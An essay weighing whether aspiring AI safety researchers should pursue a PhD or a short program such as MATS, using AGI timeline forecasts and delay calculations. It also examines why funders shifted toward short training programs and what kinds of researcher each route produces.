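Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, showed how to estimate the loss from such a delay. Alex Lawsen was an advisor at 80,000 Hours but was giving his own view. He took his numbers from Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions.

Metaculus's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was then July 2027, about four and a half years away. Its forecasters put 9% on the question having already resolved and 41% on AGI arriving after January 2029, six years away. Lawsen then made a deliberately harsh assumption, that any work done after AGI arrives is worthless. A career that starts six years late is then worth something only if AGI takes longer than six years. Since there was a 91% chance that AGI hadn't arrived yet, the delayed career keeps this share of its value:

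41 / 91 = 45%

The delay pays off if it makes the person more than 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as effective.

Lawsen argued that a six-year delay is not hopeless even when the median forecast for AGI is four and a half years away. The forecasters gave only a 7% chance of AGI arriving in 2027 itself, and an 11% chance of it not arriving before 2050.

The same method works with only a median, if the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens. If the median is *m* years away, a delay of *n* years keeps 0.5^(*n*/*m*) of the value. The Amsterdam student, with a median of 15 years, would keep 79% after a five-year PhD. The PhD would only need to make them 26% more effective to make up for the delay, so their timelines were a weak reason to skip it.

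Lawsen's calculation gives a career its full value if it starts before AGI and no value otherwise. Counting working years can give a different answer. Suppose AGI will arrive in either two years or thirty, with equal probability. By Lawsen's method, a five-year delay halves a career's expected value, so a PhD would have to double the person's impact to make up for it. But someone who starts now can expect to work for 16 years before AGI, and someone who starts in five years can expect 12.5, which is 78% as many. By this count, the PhD only has to make them 28% more effective. The two methods agree if the yearly chance of AGI is constant, but if the forecast has a long tail, delay reduces expected value by less than Lawsen's method suggests.

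### A PhD from 2027 to 2032

In July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for the "first general AI system", the more demanding of its two main AGI questions, was October 2032, almost exactly when a student starting in autumn 2027 would graduate. By late October 2026, the median had moved to November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder, which is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both forecasters had moved their medians more than a year earlier, mainly because AI agents' coding ability had improved faster than they expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*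 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts from Brendan Halstead, who gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The table applies Lawsen's method to a five-year PhD starting in autumn 2027. The calculation assumes that the milestone had not arrived when the forecast was made, and that its chance of arriving each year is constant between the dates shown.

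| Forecast | Milestone | Probability of arrival | Share of value kept | How many times as effective the PhD must make someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | 50% by October 2032 | 57% | 1.7 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 | 48% | 2.1 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2030 | 44% | 2.3 |
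| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 37% | 2.7 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 | 21% | 4.7 |

The result in the second row is close to Lawsen's, even though the median falls two years before graduation. Kokotajlo's forecast is much less favorable to the PhD, which would have to make someone nearly five times as effective to be worth doing.

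The automated coder rows probably make the PhD look worse than it should. Researchers could still do useful work after AI takes over the coding, for instance by choosing which experiments to run. Since August, the AI Futures Project has also assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would give the student more time.

MATS with its extension phase lasts about a year, so a five-year PhD takes about four years longer. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a four-year delay leaves 29% of the value, so the PhD would need to make someone 3.4 times as effective to make up for it. Many American PhDs run past five years, which makes the delay longer.

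### The November forecasts

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved to much shorter timelines. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speedup this large by then.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

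If the yearly chance stayed at the level implied by that second forecast, a PhD from 2027 to 2032 would preserve between 1% and 15% of a career's value. Even at the favorable end, it would have to make the student more than six times as effective to make up for the loss. But a constant yearly chance is a poor assumption here, because if 2027 ended without such an AI, the forecasters would have reason to think they had misjudged something and should lower their estimates for the following years.

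Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts are moving in the right direction but may go too far. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He considers a plan that needs more time than 2027 allows as bad as one that fails if AI takes longer. By that standard, doing a PhD that produces no useful work before graduation and giving up all further training are both poor plans.

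Naam is more skeptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he estimates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

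This 33-fold gap matters less than it seems to, because AI would close it in about 20 months if task length doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April. Naam's stronger evidence is that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, the gap would keep widening. Five months is a short period to base this conclusion on, though the METR estimate also concerns a recent acceleration at a single company.

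Forecasts have also changed quickly compared with the length of a PhD. Lawsen didn't name the Metaculus question he used in early 2023, but it was probably the easier of the two, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which then had a median of July 2027. The median was December 2026 in December 2024, August 2028 in July 2026, and September 2027 in late October 2026, close to where it was when Lawsen wrote.

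The forecast for the harder question has moved further. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 in October 2025, and November 2030 in October 2026. Someone using this median to choose between a PhD and a short program could easily have changed their mind twice before finishing the first year.

### Kidd's three dates

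In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Kidd (2023) proposed a way to choose a plan without betting on one date for AGI. Although he co-led MATS, a short program, he worried about newcomers who adopted short timelines and dropped everything to work on projects that might produce results soon. He thought many of them lacked the research experience to make much difference in that time.

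His procedure has four steps:

1. Write down how likely you think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work toward the plan with the highest result.

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value. The title includes a tilde, meaning "approximately", because Kidd also suggested blending plans.

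Some invented numbers show how sensitive the answer is. Suppose someone in 2023 had three plans, and estimated their impact as follows:

| Plan | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program, then an urgent project | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Short program, then a research job | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| PhD | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Kidd's procedure uses each plan's impact only for the date it was designed for, which gives impacts of 3, 4 and 10. If the person assigns those dates probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the plans score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the PhD ranks first even though it is designed for the least likely date. If ten percentage points move from 2042 to 2027, the scores become 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0, and the PhD ranks last.

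The answer also changes if each plan's score includes what it would achieve at the other dates. With the original probabilities, the urgent project and the PhD both score 3.2, and the research job scores highest at 3.6. A research job does reasonably well whenever AGI arrives, but Kidd's four steps leave that out of the score. He partly makes up for this by suggesting that risk-averse readers choose a plan with some impact at all three dates, such as a short-term project that also builds skills for later.

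Kidd wrote the post in half an hour, after a few hours of thought, and readers raised several problems. One reader, who thought AGI would probably arrive within five years, asked why Kidd hadn't used 2024, 2026 and 2028. He replied that they could choose other years. The choice of years matters more now that 2027 is only weeks away, because someone who kept his original dates would be choosing between AGI next year and AGI in 2032.

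Another reader considered someone who would have eight times as much impact if timelines are long, but who thinks short timelines are seven times as likely. The procedure favors the long-term plan by eight to seven. The reader thought that working for years on a premise you think is probably false would create a lot of cognitive dissonance and might backfire. Such a small advantage is also well within the error of any such estimate.

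Others questioned whether newcomers need years of preparation. One pointed out that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, although they generally had a background in machine learning. Another recommended trying research through an internship before committing to graduate school, because people who have never done research can't easily predict whether they would be good at it. A short program lets them find out and still apply for a PhD afterward.

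### When work is worth most

The calculations so far treat a year of research as equally useful whenever it happens. A commenter on Lawsen's post objected that early work is worth much more than later work, because the field is still small. They thought AI safety was probably growing by at least 40% a year, and would still be growing by 10–20% a year or more when the danger arrived. Extra work now might therefore be worth three to ten times as much as the same work ten years later.

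Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the top of the commenter's range requires somewhat faster growth. Over the five years of a PhD, the factor is 1.6 to 2.5. If a PhD postponed every year of someone's career by five years, that growth would raise the improvement required under Metaculus's October forecast from about 2.1 times to between three and five times.

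Lawsen replied that a PhD mainly replaces the most junior years of a career rather than postponing the whole career. Someone on another path would spend part of those years learning the basics, and the senior years come at the same time on either path. This argument holds only if a new PhD graduate is about as capable as someone with five years of work experience, which depends on the skills each route teaches.

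He also gave reasons why later work might be worth more. Researchers will have a much better idea of what AGI looks like shortly before it arrives, so they will waste less effort on the wrong problems. And if the field grows mainly by adding junior people, it will need more experienced researchers to direct them. The commenter agreed that they should have mentioned such reasons, but neither estimated how large these effects were.

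Some research also has to happen in sequence. The commenter argued that 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. This is a good reason to start slow research early, but it doesn't settle whether to do it in a PhD. Learning to lead research is also slow. If Adam Gleave is right that it typically takes about five years, a field that wants more research leads in 2032 needs to start training them around 2027.

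### What a student does in the meantime

The largest weakness in treating a PhD as a delay is that PhD students do research. Lawsen compared the degree, apart from the early coursework, to an entry-level research job. His examples were Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns published in the second year of his PhD. He picked them because they were impressive, so they are weak evidence about the average student.

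The calculation can include this research. Let *k* be the share of a career's value that remains after the PhD, and *f* the amount of useful work a student does during the PhD, as a fraction of what they would have done in a job. The PhD breaks even if it makes the student this many times as effective afterward:

(1 − *f*(1 − *k*)) / *k*

If the student does half as much useful work during the PhD as they would have done in a job, the required improvement falls from 2.1 times to 1.5 times on Metaculus's October forecast, and from 4.7 times to 2.8 times on Kokotajlo's April forecast. A student who did as much useful work as in a job would lose nothing by doing the PhD, however short timelines were.

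But short timelines may themselves reduce *f*. Lawsen thought that AGI was more likely to come soon if developers could reach it by scaling current methods, and academics find it harder than company researchers to work on the most advanced models. Some students also can't work on safety at all because they have no suitable supervisor. A PhD purely for building skills looks worst on short timelines.

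A PhD student whose timelines suddenly shorten can also leave for direct work. Lawsen pointed out that it's easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one. Someone who turns down a PhD in 2027 and decides in 2029 that they want one has to reapply and start from the beginning. The option to leave is particularly valuable for a student starting in autumn 2027, because most of the year covered by the November forecasts will have passed before the first class. If a superhuman AI researcher appears in the first year of the PhD, the student can leave having lost one year instead of five.

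Leaving a PhD early only helps if there is enough warning. As Lawsen acknowledged, if a student's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it's too late to switch. But someone who planned for short timelines and turned out to be wrong still has time to change course. In his post, Zvi quotes Lifland as being very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. On that view, a student who waits for clear evidence before leaving might have very little time left to do anything useful.

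Lawsen concluded that personal fit matters far more than timelines. Some people would do badly in a PhD even if AGI were a century away. He also thought it looked like a mistake to do a PhD for work that didn't require one without first checking whether one could go straight into that work.

A commenter accepted the point about fit but not the conclusion, arguing that if timelines have become shorter, fewer people should do PhDs and each needs to be a better fit for one than before. This seems right. On the table's figures, moving from Metaculus's July forecast to Kokotajlo's raises the required improvement from 1.7 times to 4.7 times, which would rule out many people who otherwise had a good case for a PhD. Lawsen thought the best number of PhDs had changed less than the commenter believed, and he was skeptical of deciding centrally how many people should take each path.

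### Should people act as if timelines are short?

Someone who thinks long timelines are more likely might still choose the short program. A commenter on Lawsen's post suggested that a community giving short, medium and long timelines a third of the probability each might be right to put 70% of its effort into short timelines, since it could have more impact there.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this argument by comparing three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be correct, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

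The usual case for focusing on 2027 is that fewer people would have time to work on the problem and the risk of AI takeover would be higher, so each person could reduce it more. Forethought accepts both points. But with more time, the field could train more researchers, start new organizations and learn which strategies work.

Forethought also considers how much preventing an AI takeover would achieve, since the future could still go badly, for instance if a handful of people used AI to seize power. Two of the note's authors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chances of avoiding this and several other failures. Multiplying these chances gives a rough value for a future without AI takeover. For 2027, Mia arrived at 0.21 and Will at 0.044. For 2035, the values were 0.27 and 0.068. Their values differ widely, but both rated the 2035 future more highly, Mia by 29% and Will by 54%.

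A person therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by about 30–50% more there than in the 2035 scenario. For example, someone who could reduce it by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by up to about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately would meet this condition, and thinks they should focus on shorter timelines. It thinks funders should plan for something closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend large sums effectively before 2027. For work on making the future better, rather than preventing an AI takeover, it tentatively recommends planning for 2045.

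Forethought says the shortest timeline would leave little time to train and bring in new researchers, which is a problem for a 12-week program as well as for a PhD. Its argument for urgent direct work therefore applies better to experienced researchers who can start immediately than to newcomers choosing between the two. The 2035 scenario leaves a newcomer time for either route. Someone who starts a five-year PhD in 2027 would have three years left after graduating, while someone who starts a year in a short program in 2027 would have seven.

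These estimates are rough, and the note says that making them on a different day could easily have put the 2027 future ahead. Forethought published the note in January 2026, before the latest forecasts. If someone now thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, a 30–50% difference in the value of the future won't outweigh that. Planning mainly for 2035 would make sense only if they also expected to have at least twice as much impact in that scenario, on top of the higher value of that future.

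## Was it timelines that moved the funders?

Coefficient Giving cites short timelines as one of two reasons for spending more on AI safety, and faster, than it used to. There is much less evidence that short timelines led Coefficient Giving or any other funder to replace PhD fellowships with months-long programs. A reason counts as stated if a funder or program leader gave it, implied if it follows from something else they said or did, and conjectured if someone is guessing at their motives. Short timelines are mostly a conjectured reason for the change in training.

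### What Coefficient Giving has said

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives two reasons for the urgency. The first is that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. The head of grantmaking in those two areas wrote that their own timelines had become shorter, largely because of progress in AI capabilities, revenue growth at AI companies and their daily use of AI. The second reason is that a wave of new philanthropic money might be coming. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years.

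Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year alone.

It's hard to say how much of this is due to timelines, because Coefficient Giving also expanded its giving to global health. According to EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 budget for programs recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. The main stated reason was that it expected more money from Good Ventures and other funders. That expectation was enough to justify a nearly sixfold increase in this budget, while AI safety giving was on course to roughly triple.

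The two reasons also tend to strengthen together. Fast growth at AI companies shortens people's timelines and enriches the companies' shareholders, some of whom plan to give their money away. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending.

Few of the grants that Coefficient Giving describes as examples of its new urgency are for training. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. The closest to a training grant is $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Short timelines are a stated reason for such speed, but many top mathematicians presumably have PhDs already, so the grant offers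 little guidance on how to train someone without one.

Coefficient Giving also has a team, launched by Claire Zabel in 2025, that plans specifically for short timelines. The funder's other AI teams are organized by theme and hedge across different timelines. Her staff profile, *Claire Zabel*, describes the new team's job as finding and carrying out new initiatives that she thinks would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. It doesn't name the initiatives, so it's unclear whether they include training.

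Zabel previously ran the team responsible for capacity building, from 2018 to 2024. Those years include the last PhD class and most of MATS's early growth. She may already have favored short programs because of her timelines, but this is conjecture. The short-timelines team can't have caused either change, because it began about three years after Open Philanthropy announced its last PhD fellows.

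Open Philanthropy's public explanation of its training grants was much less urgent. As late as September 2025, its capacity-building call said transformative progress in AI was possible in "the coming decades". The call did not give timelines as a reason for funding short programs, although all three of its hypothetical training projects were short: a summer research fellowship, a two-week bootcamp and an online course. Open Philanthropy was still interested in new programs for technical alignment research, but thought other subjects, such as information security, might be more neglected.

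"The coming decades" includes the next few years, so the call is compatible with short timelines. But it shows that Open Philanthropy could argue for funding short programs without assuming timelines are short. People have paid for summer schools and internships in many fields where nobody expects the work to be automated soon.

### Program leaders and career advisers

Ryan Kidd discussed his timelines with The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026. He compared MATS to an index fund because it supports many theories of how to make AI safe. MATS generally relies on public forecasts, and he took mid-2033 as a reasonable median for AGI, with a 20% chance by 2028. He wanted to give extra weight to scenarios in which AGI arrives before 2033, since they leave less time for research and policy. He hadn't surveyed MATS's mentors but guessed they would say something similar.

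This is a stated reason for urgency at MATS, but Kidd didn't connect it to the length of the program. Someone who started a five-year PhD in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031, before Kidd's median date. He also defended research that might take people decades, arguing that AI systems could later do much of the remaining work quickly. An organization that cared only about the next two or three years would have little reason to support such projects.

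On another podcast, Into AI Safety, Kidd came closer to saying that timelines explained the funding. He said that in MATS's early days, its grant managers were more skeptical and spent more time discussing which research it should support. That was before the money "really started flowing" and before the funder, like everyone else, "woke up to the nearness of AGI".

Kidd has dealt with these grantmakers for years, so his account deserves some weight, but it is still a grantee's conjecture about a funder's motives. In the same interview he gave a more detailed explanation, that Open Philanthropy came to trust how MATS chose its mentors. He had tried to work out how the funder made decisions and then copied the process. MATS set up a selection committee of the experts the funder consulted, or would have consulted, about its own grants. The funder liked the system and gave MATS more money over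 time.

Kidd said MATS had been choosing mentors without consulting the funder for at least two and a half years. He compared MATS to a regranter, an organization that distributes a funder's money using its own judgment. Kidd has a reason to credit MATS's work for its growth. But that explanation fits the early grants better than a sudden change in funders' views does, because Open Philanthropy was already giving MATS millions of dollars in 2022.

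Career advisers may have influenced applicants, even if they didn't influence funders. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, about how people should plan their careers now that AI might soon automate AI research. Todd was shocked in February when people with good forecasting records gave this a 10% chance of happening in 2026. The resulting advice includes a playbook for moving within months into work on AI risk, including operations, communications and policy as well as research.

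Todd considers three scenarios: AGI by about 2030, an automated AI researcher in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last decades. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says younger people should generally focus on the middle scenario. A new graduate can do little right away, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much. The same reasoning could support a PhD for a student who would learn a lot from one.

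In August 2026, 80,000 Hours was also still telling readers that the decision to do a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". Its guide to technical research repeats Lawsen's main arguments. Adam Gleave reviewed the guide, so it isn't independent support for his view of PhDs, but it also doesn't support the idea that advisers abandoned the PhD because of AI timelines.

Short timelines seem to have put some applicants off PhDs. A reader of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* wrote that almost everyone they knew was avoiding one for personal reasons "(and also timelines)". *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* warns that three to seven years is a long time if timelines might be short, but it also criticizes supervisors and points out that machine learning employers care little about degrees. In both cases, timelines are an additional reason for a choice that people might have made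 anyway. PhD fellowships still had many more applicants than places.

### Other reasons to fund short programs

Limited staff time is probably the best-supported alternative to short timelines as an explanation for what moved the philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Open Philanthropy had to select its PhD fellows itself from hundreds of applicants, but when it funds a MATS cohort, MATS selects the participants.

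Open Philanthropy has handed over other small grants. In 2025, it transferred its funding program for university AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that also runs the research mentorship program SPAR. Kairos combined the program with its own support program to create the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives student organizers money and mentoring, and expected to fund groups at about the same level as before. The stated reasons for the transfer were that a smaller organization could be more flexible and offer organizers more tailored support, with no mention of AI timelines.

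Staff time was also a stated reason for closing the Century Fellowship. For the PhD fellowship, this reason is only implied, and it doesn't fully explain the closure. Open Philanthropy could have paid another organization to run a PhD program, as it paid MATS to run a short one, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

Short programs also produce results before the next funding decision. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of the fellows in that extension had published their research in some form by December 2024. Open Philanthropy made many of its grants to MATS one or two cohorts at a time, so it could stop if results like these were poor. Kidd says that large nonprofit funders often start new organizations with three to six months of money, so that they can produce something before asking for more. A PhD student may also publish within a year, but the funder has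 to wait much longer to learn whether the student can lead research. The way funders made these grants implies that they preferred short programs for this reason, though they did not say so.

Location may also matter. Kidd told Into AI Safety that people in shared offices in Berkeley and London learn a lot that nobody publishes, and that newcomers can get much of the benefit by visiting for about three months and then going home. This is the closest he came to explaining why a program should be short, and the reason would apply equally if AGI were 30 years away.

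Many of the people who could supervise newcomers also work outside universities. The host of The Cognitive Revolution named four MATS mentors who had been on his show, from Redwood Research, Goodfire, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four podcast guests are not a representative sample, and showing that professors have been leaving for companies would require a count of academics who supervised safety students in 2021 and have since moved.

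Compute explains the shift to short programs less well than it first appears to. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget more for compute, and short programs provide much more of it than the old PhD fellowships did. But a funder could also have given PhD students a larger research allowance, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use tools that are open to students too.

Recruitment may be another motive for companies, because they can learn a lot about a potential employee from four months of supervised work. Anthropic's fellows also work on the company's own priorities, which makes the program more useful as a trial. This motive is conjecture, though plausible. It might explain why companies started their own programs, but not why philanthropists paid for MATS.

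Funders have since begun to worry about a different shortage, that of founders. EA Funds argues that fellowships, courses and research programs already do a lot to find and develop people, but that much less exists to help start new organizations. Coefficient Giving says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. EA Funds also describes a PhD as one of the "safer options" that people might have to choose if they can't get a grant in time. This implies that EA Funds would rather they did the project they sought a grant for, but it was making a point about slow grantmaking, not about when AGI will arrive.

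### What would tell these explanations apart?

The explanations make different predictions about grants other than PhD fellowships.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Funders cut long grants of every kind after their forecasts shorten | Coefficient Giving recently approved a three-year grant to Epoch AI |
| Limited staff time | Funders hand small grants to specialist organizations, whatever their length | Open Philanthropy did this for university groups but apparently not for PhDs |
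| Early results | Short programs also grow in fields that AI timelines affect less | Unclear |
| Mentors and compute outside universities | Long training posts outside universities grow too | MATS announced residencies of up to two years in August 2026 |

MATS, known for its 12-week fellowships, added the MATS Residency as a two-year alternative to a PhD. This would be an odd choice if short timelines were the main concern. It makes more sense if funders and program leaders object to universities more than to long training. However, a single small program is limited evidence, and its researchers may do useful work from the first month, which could make it compatible with short timelines.

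The timing of the PhD cuts also counts against timelines as the main cause. Open Philanthropy seems to have stopped inviting applications before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Future of Life Institute's classes shrank most between 2022 and 2023. Coefficient Giving's short-timelines team and its largest spending increases came later, in 2025 and 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation was starting a new PhD fellowship.

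Some grantmakers may have had short timelines in 2022 without saying so publicly, in which case the dates would fit a timelines explanation better. A forecast or planning document from that year would be more informative than anything the funders have written since. It would be especially useful to know whether the people running Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowship had shortened their forecasts before deciding not to open another round.

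## Which kinds of researcher does each route produce?

A PhD seems better suited to producing research leads, while short programs more often produce people who can do good research on someone else's agenda. In 2024, employers told MATS they mainly wanted people to run experiments. By late 2025, many expected AI to take over much of that work, which would make leads and managers more valuable.

### Gleave's case for the PhD

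Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks people learn to choose good research questions by trying many ideas and finding out which fail. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he says strong programmers and mathematicians can test more ideas, but they still have to learn from the results. He also wants students to learn how other good researchers, including postdocs, senior students and professors besides their advisor, judge ideas. He thinks students are on their way to becoming research leads once they often disagree with their advisor.

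At six months per idea, a MATS fellow who stays for the extension phase sees the results of about two ideas, while a PhD student could see the results of ten in five years. The gap is smaller in fields with quick results, such as mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

Gleave thinks the usual alternatives to a PhD each lack something. Research engineers at companies learn to run experiments faster than PhD students do, but their managers often decide what they work on. Safety nonprofits often have set agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well. Independent researchers choose their own questions, but by default they work alone and without a mentor. He adds that most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs. This is weaker evidence for the PhD route than it seems, because companies may have recruited where most trained researchers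 were.

Gleave doesn't compare the PhD with mentored research programs. By his criteria, the programs would do well on mentoring but badly on the amount of time they give fellows. How much fellows learn about choosing research questions would depend on the mentor. Fellows who pick from a list of project ideas, as Anthropic's do, probably get less practice than those who have to come up with their own.

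He also doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. He says it isn't the best preparation for most roles, including engineering, communications and operations. Even an aspiring lead would probably do better as an engineer at a top safety nonprofit than as a student in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. If current approaches to AI safety are more or less sufficient, the field needs people to implement them more than it needs new agendas.

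### The value of the degree

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* also argues that large organizations often rely on degrees when they can't judge technical ability themselves, and that government agencies do this much more than small startups.

The post is for people who have finished a program such as MATS, or the machine learning course ARENA, and have no firm plans. It recommends that they apply for a PhD but doesn't insist that they enroll. Applying costs about $80 per university and takes a few days to a few weeks of work in total. The PhD starts almost a year later, so applicants have time to look for other opportunities. One commenter pointed out that studying in the United States is also among the easiest ways for a foreigner to get long-term permission to work there. Anthropic's fellows program doesn't offer this benefit because it doesn't sponsor visas.

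*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who started a PhD in Germany and left, calls the credential a bad reason for an aspiring machine learning researcher to do a PhD. The people leading the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. But the post accepts that a PhD adds credibility in AI governance and helps people rise in some organizations. The two posts mostly disagree about which employers a reader is likely to want to impress.

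### Objections to the PhD, and replies

The author who left a PhD also objects that universities have too little compute and that students can't examine the internals of the most advanced commercial models. When a reader asked how much compute mattered, the author called it a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget has to like it enough to try it at scale. Interpretability and benchmark design need less compute. Still, the author regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of compute. This weakens Gleave's argument a little, since a student can't learn from an idea they never test.

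The author and Gleave both think fast feedback is essential, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Gleave is thinking of a student with an excellent advisor and other good researchers nearby. The author describes a student who works alone and meets once a week with a supervisor who may know little about the topic. A company or nonprofit usually provides more contact with a manager and a team. Both concede that much depends on the individual mentor. MATS also promises its fellows a minimum of one meeting a week, so isolation in a PhD probably has more to do with a lack of contact during the rest of the week than with how often the student meets the supervisor.

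The author's stronger objection is that incentives often lead academics to ask whether a project is publishable before they ask whether it would help, and most papers have no effect on the world. People inside AI companies hear about urgent safety problems as they arise, while academics may spend years on a problem they have convinced themselves matters.

Gleave agrees that academic incentives have little to do with real-world impact, except in departments where other people care about safety. He might also reply that an engineer at a company knows which problems matter but often can't choose which to work on. The author accepts much of this, and lists research taste (good judgment about which ideas to pursue) among the good reasons to do a PhD. People don't develop it if a boss always tells them what to do, but some PhD supervisors also tell students what to work on, because they hired them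 for a particular grant.

Gleave calls the mental health of graduate students notoriously bad, but he suspects that independent researchers and staff at some safety nonprofits fare no better.

The author also makes an argument for the PhD that Gleave doesn't. A safety-minded student may take a university place from someone with no interest in safety, and so increase the number of safety researchers. A job at a safety organization would probably have gone to another safety researcher anyway, as would a place at MATS, which turns away nearly everyone who applies.

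One commenter thought anyone who wants to do research should take a PhD place if they can get one and join short programs along the way, since a PhD is the easiest research funding to get without a doctorate. This seems like good advice for people whose supervisors allow the short programs. However, *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that dropping out may upset an advisor and have bad effects on the safety community. For example, the advisor might become reluctant to take another student who cares about safety.

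### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS wanted to know whether AI safety was short of research leads, as many people claimed. In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues reported on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three types, though many experienced people fit more than one.

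| Type | What they do | Demand in 2024 | What a short program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Turns theoretical ideas into new lines of experimental research | Low at existing organizations | Provide time and people to argue with, though development is slow |
| Iterator | Runs many experiments and quickly decides what to try next | High almost everywhere | Train a technically strong person fairly quickly |
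| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, with enough technical knowledge to help researchers | Highest at organizations with 10–30 staff | Teach them about the field, since management skills come mainly from jobs |

Safety teams at AI companies had more experiments waiting than people to run them, so they wanted experienced Iterators. Small organizations usually existed to pursue one founder's ideas and had little use for a second Connector. Universities also mostly wanted Iterators, but rated Connectors more highly than companies did.

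The claimed shortage of research leadership was real mainly at mid-sized organizations, and even there people skills often mattered more than original insight. This is some evidence against Gleave's claim that research leads are one of the field's key shortages. But the leads he describes overlap with both Connectors and experienced Iterators, so employers uninterested in Connectors may still have been short of leads.

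A commenter said that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Connectors might matter most in founding new organizations, but yams and colleagues deliberately said little about the people needed for that work. Low demand from employers is therefore weak evidence of how useful another good Connector would be.

Becoming a research lead can make it harder to earn a living. One self-described research lead who read Gleave, Ortega and McGowan agreed with most of their case for the PhD but felt uneasy about encouraging more people to become leads. This reader said that large funders mostly wanted proposals on topics they had already chosen, smaller grants were slow to arrive and lasted a year at most, and universities paid much less than a research contributor earns. The reader was tempted to leave the field for a while.

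MATS concluded that it should favor Iterators in selection. It acknowledged that most people need years to acquire the skills to contribute, so with only ten weeks for research, it relied heavily on finding applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". Iterators are the easiest to find because much of their ability shows in their papers, code and test results. Recognizing a promising Connector usually takes several experts weeks of conversation.

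This suggests that short programs teach fewer new skills than their graduates' abilities might imply. They may still be useful, because finding capable engineers and introducing them to safety researchers saves employers considerable work.

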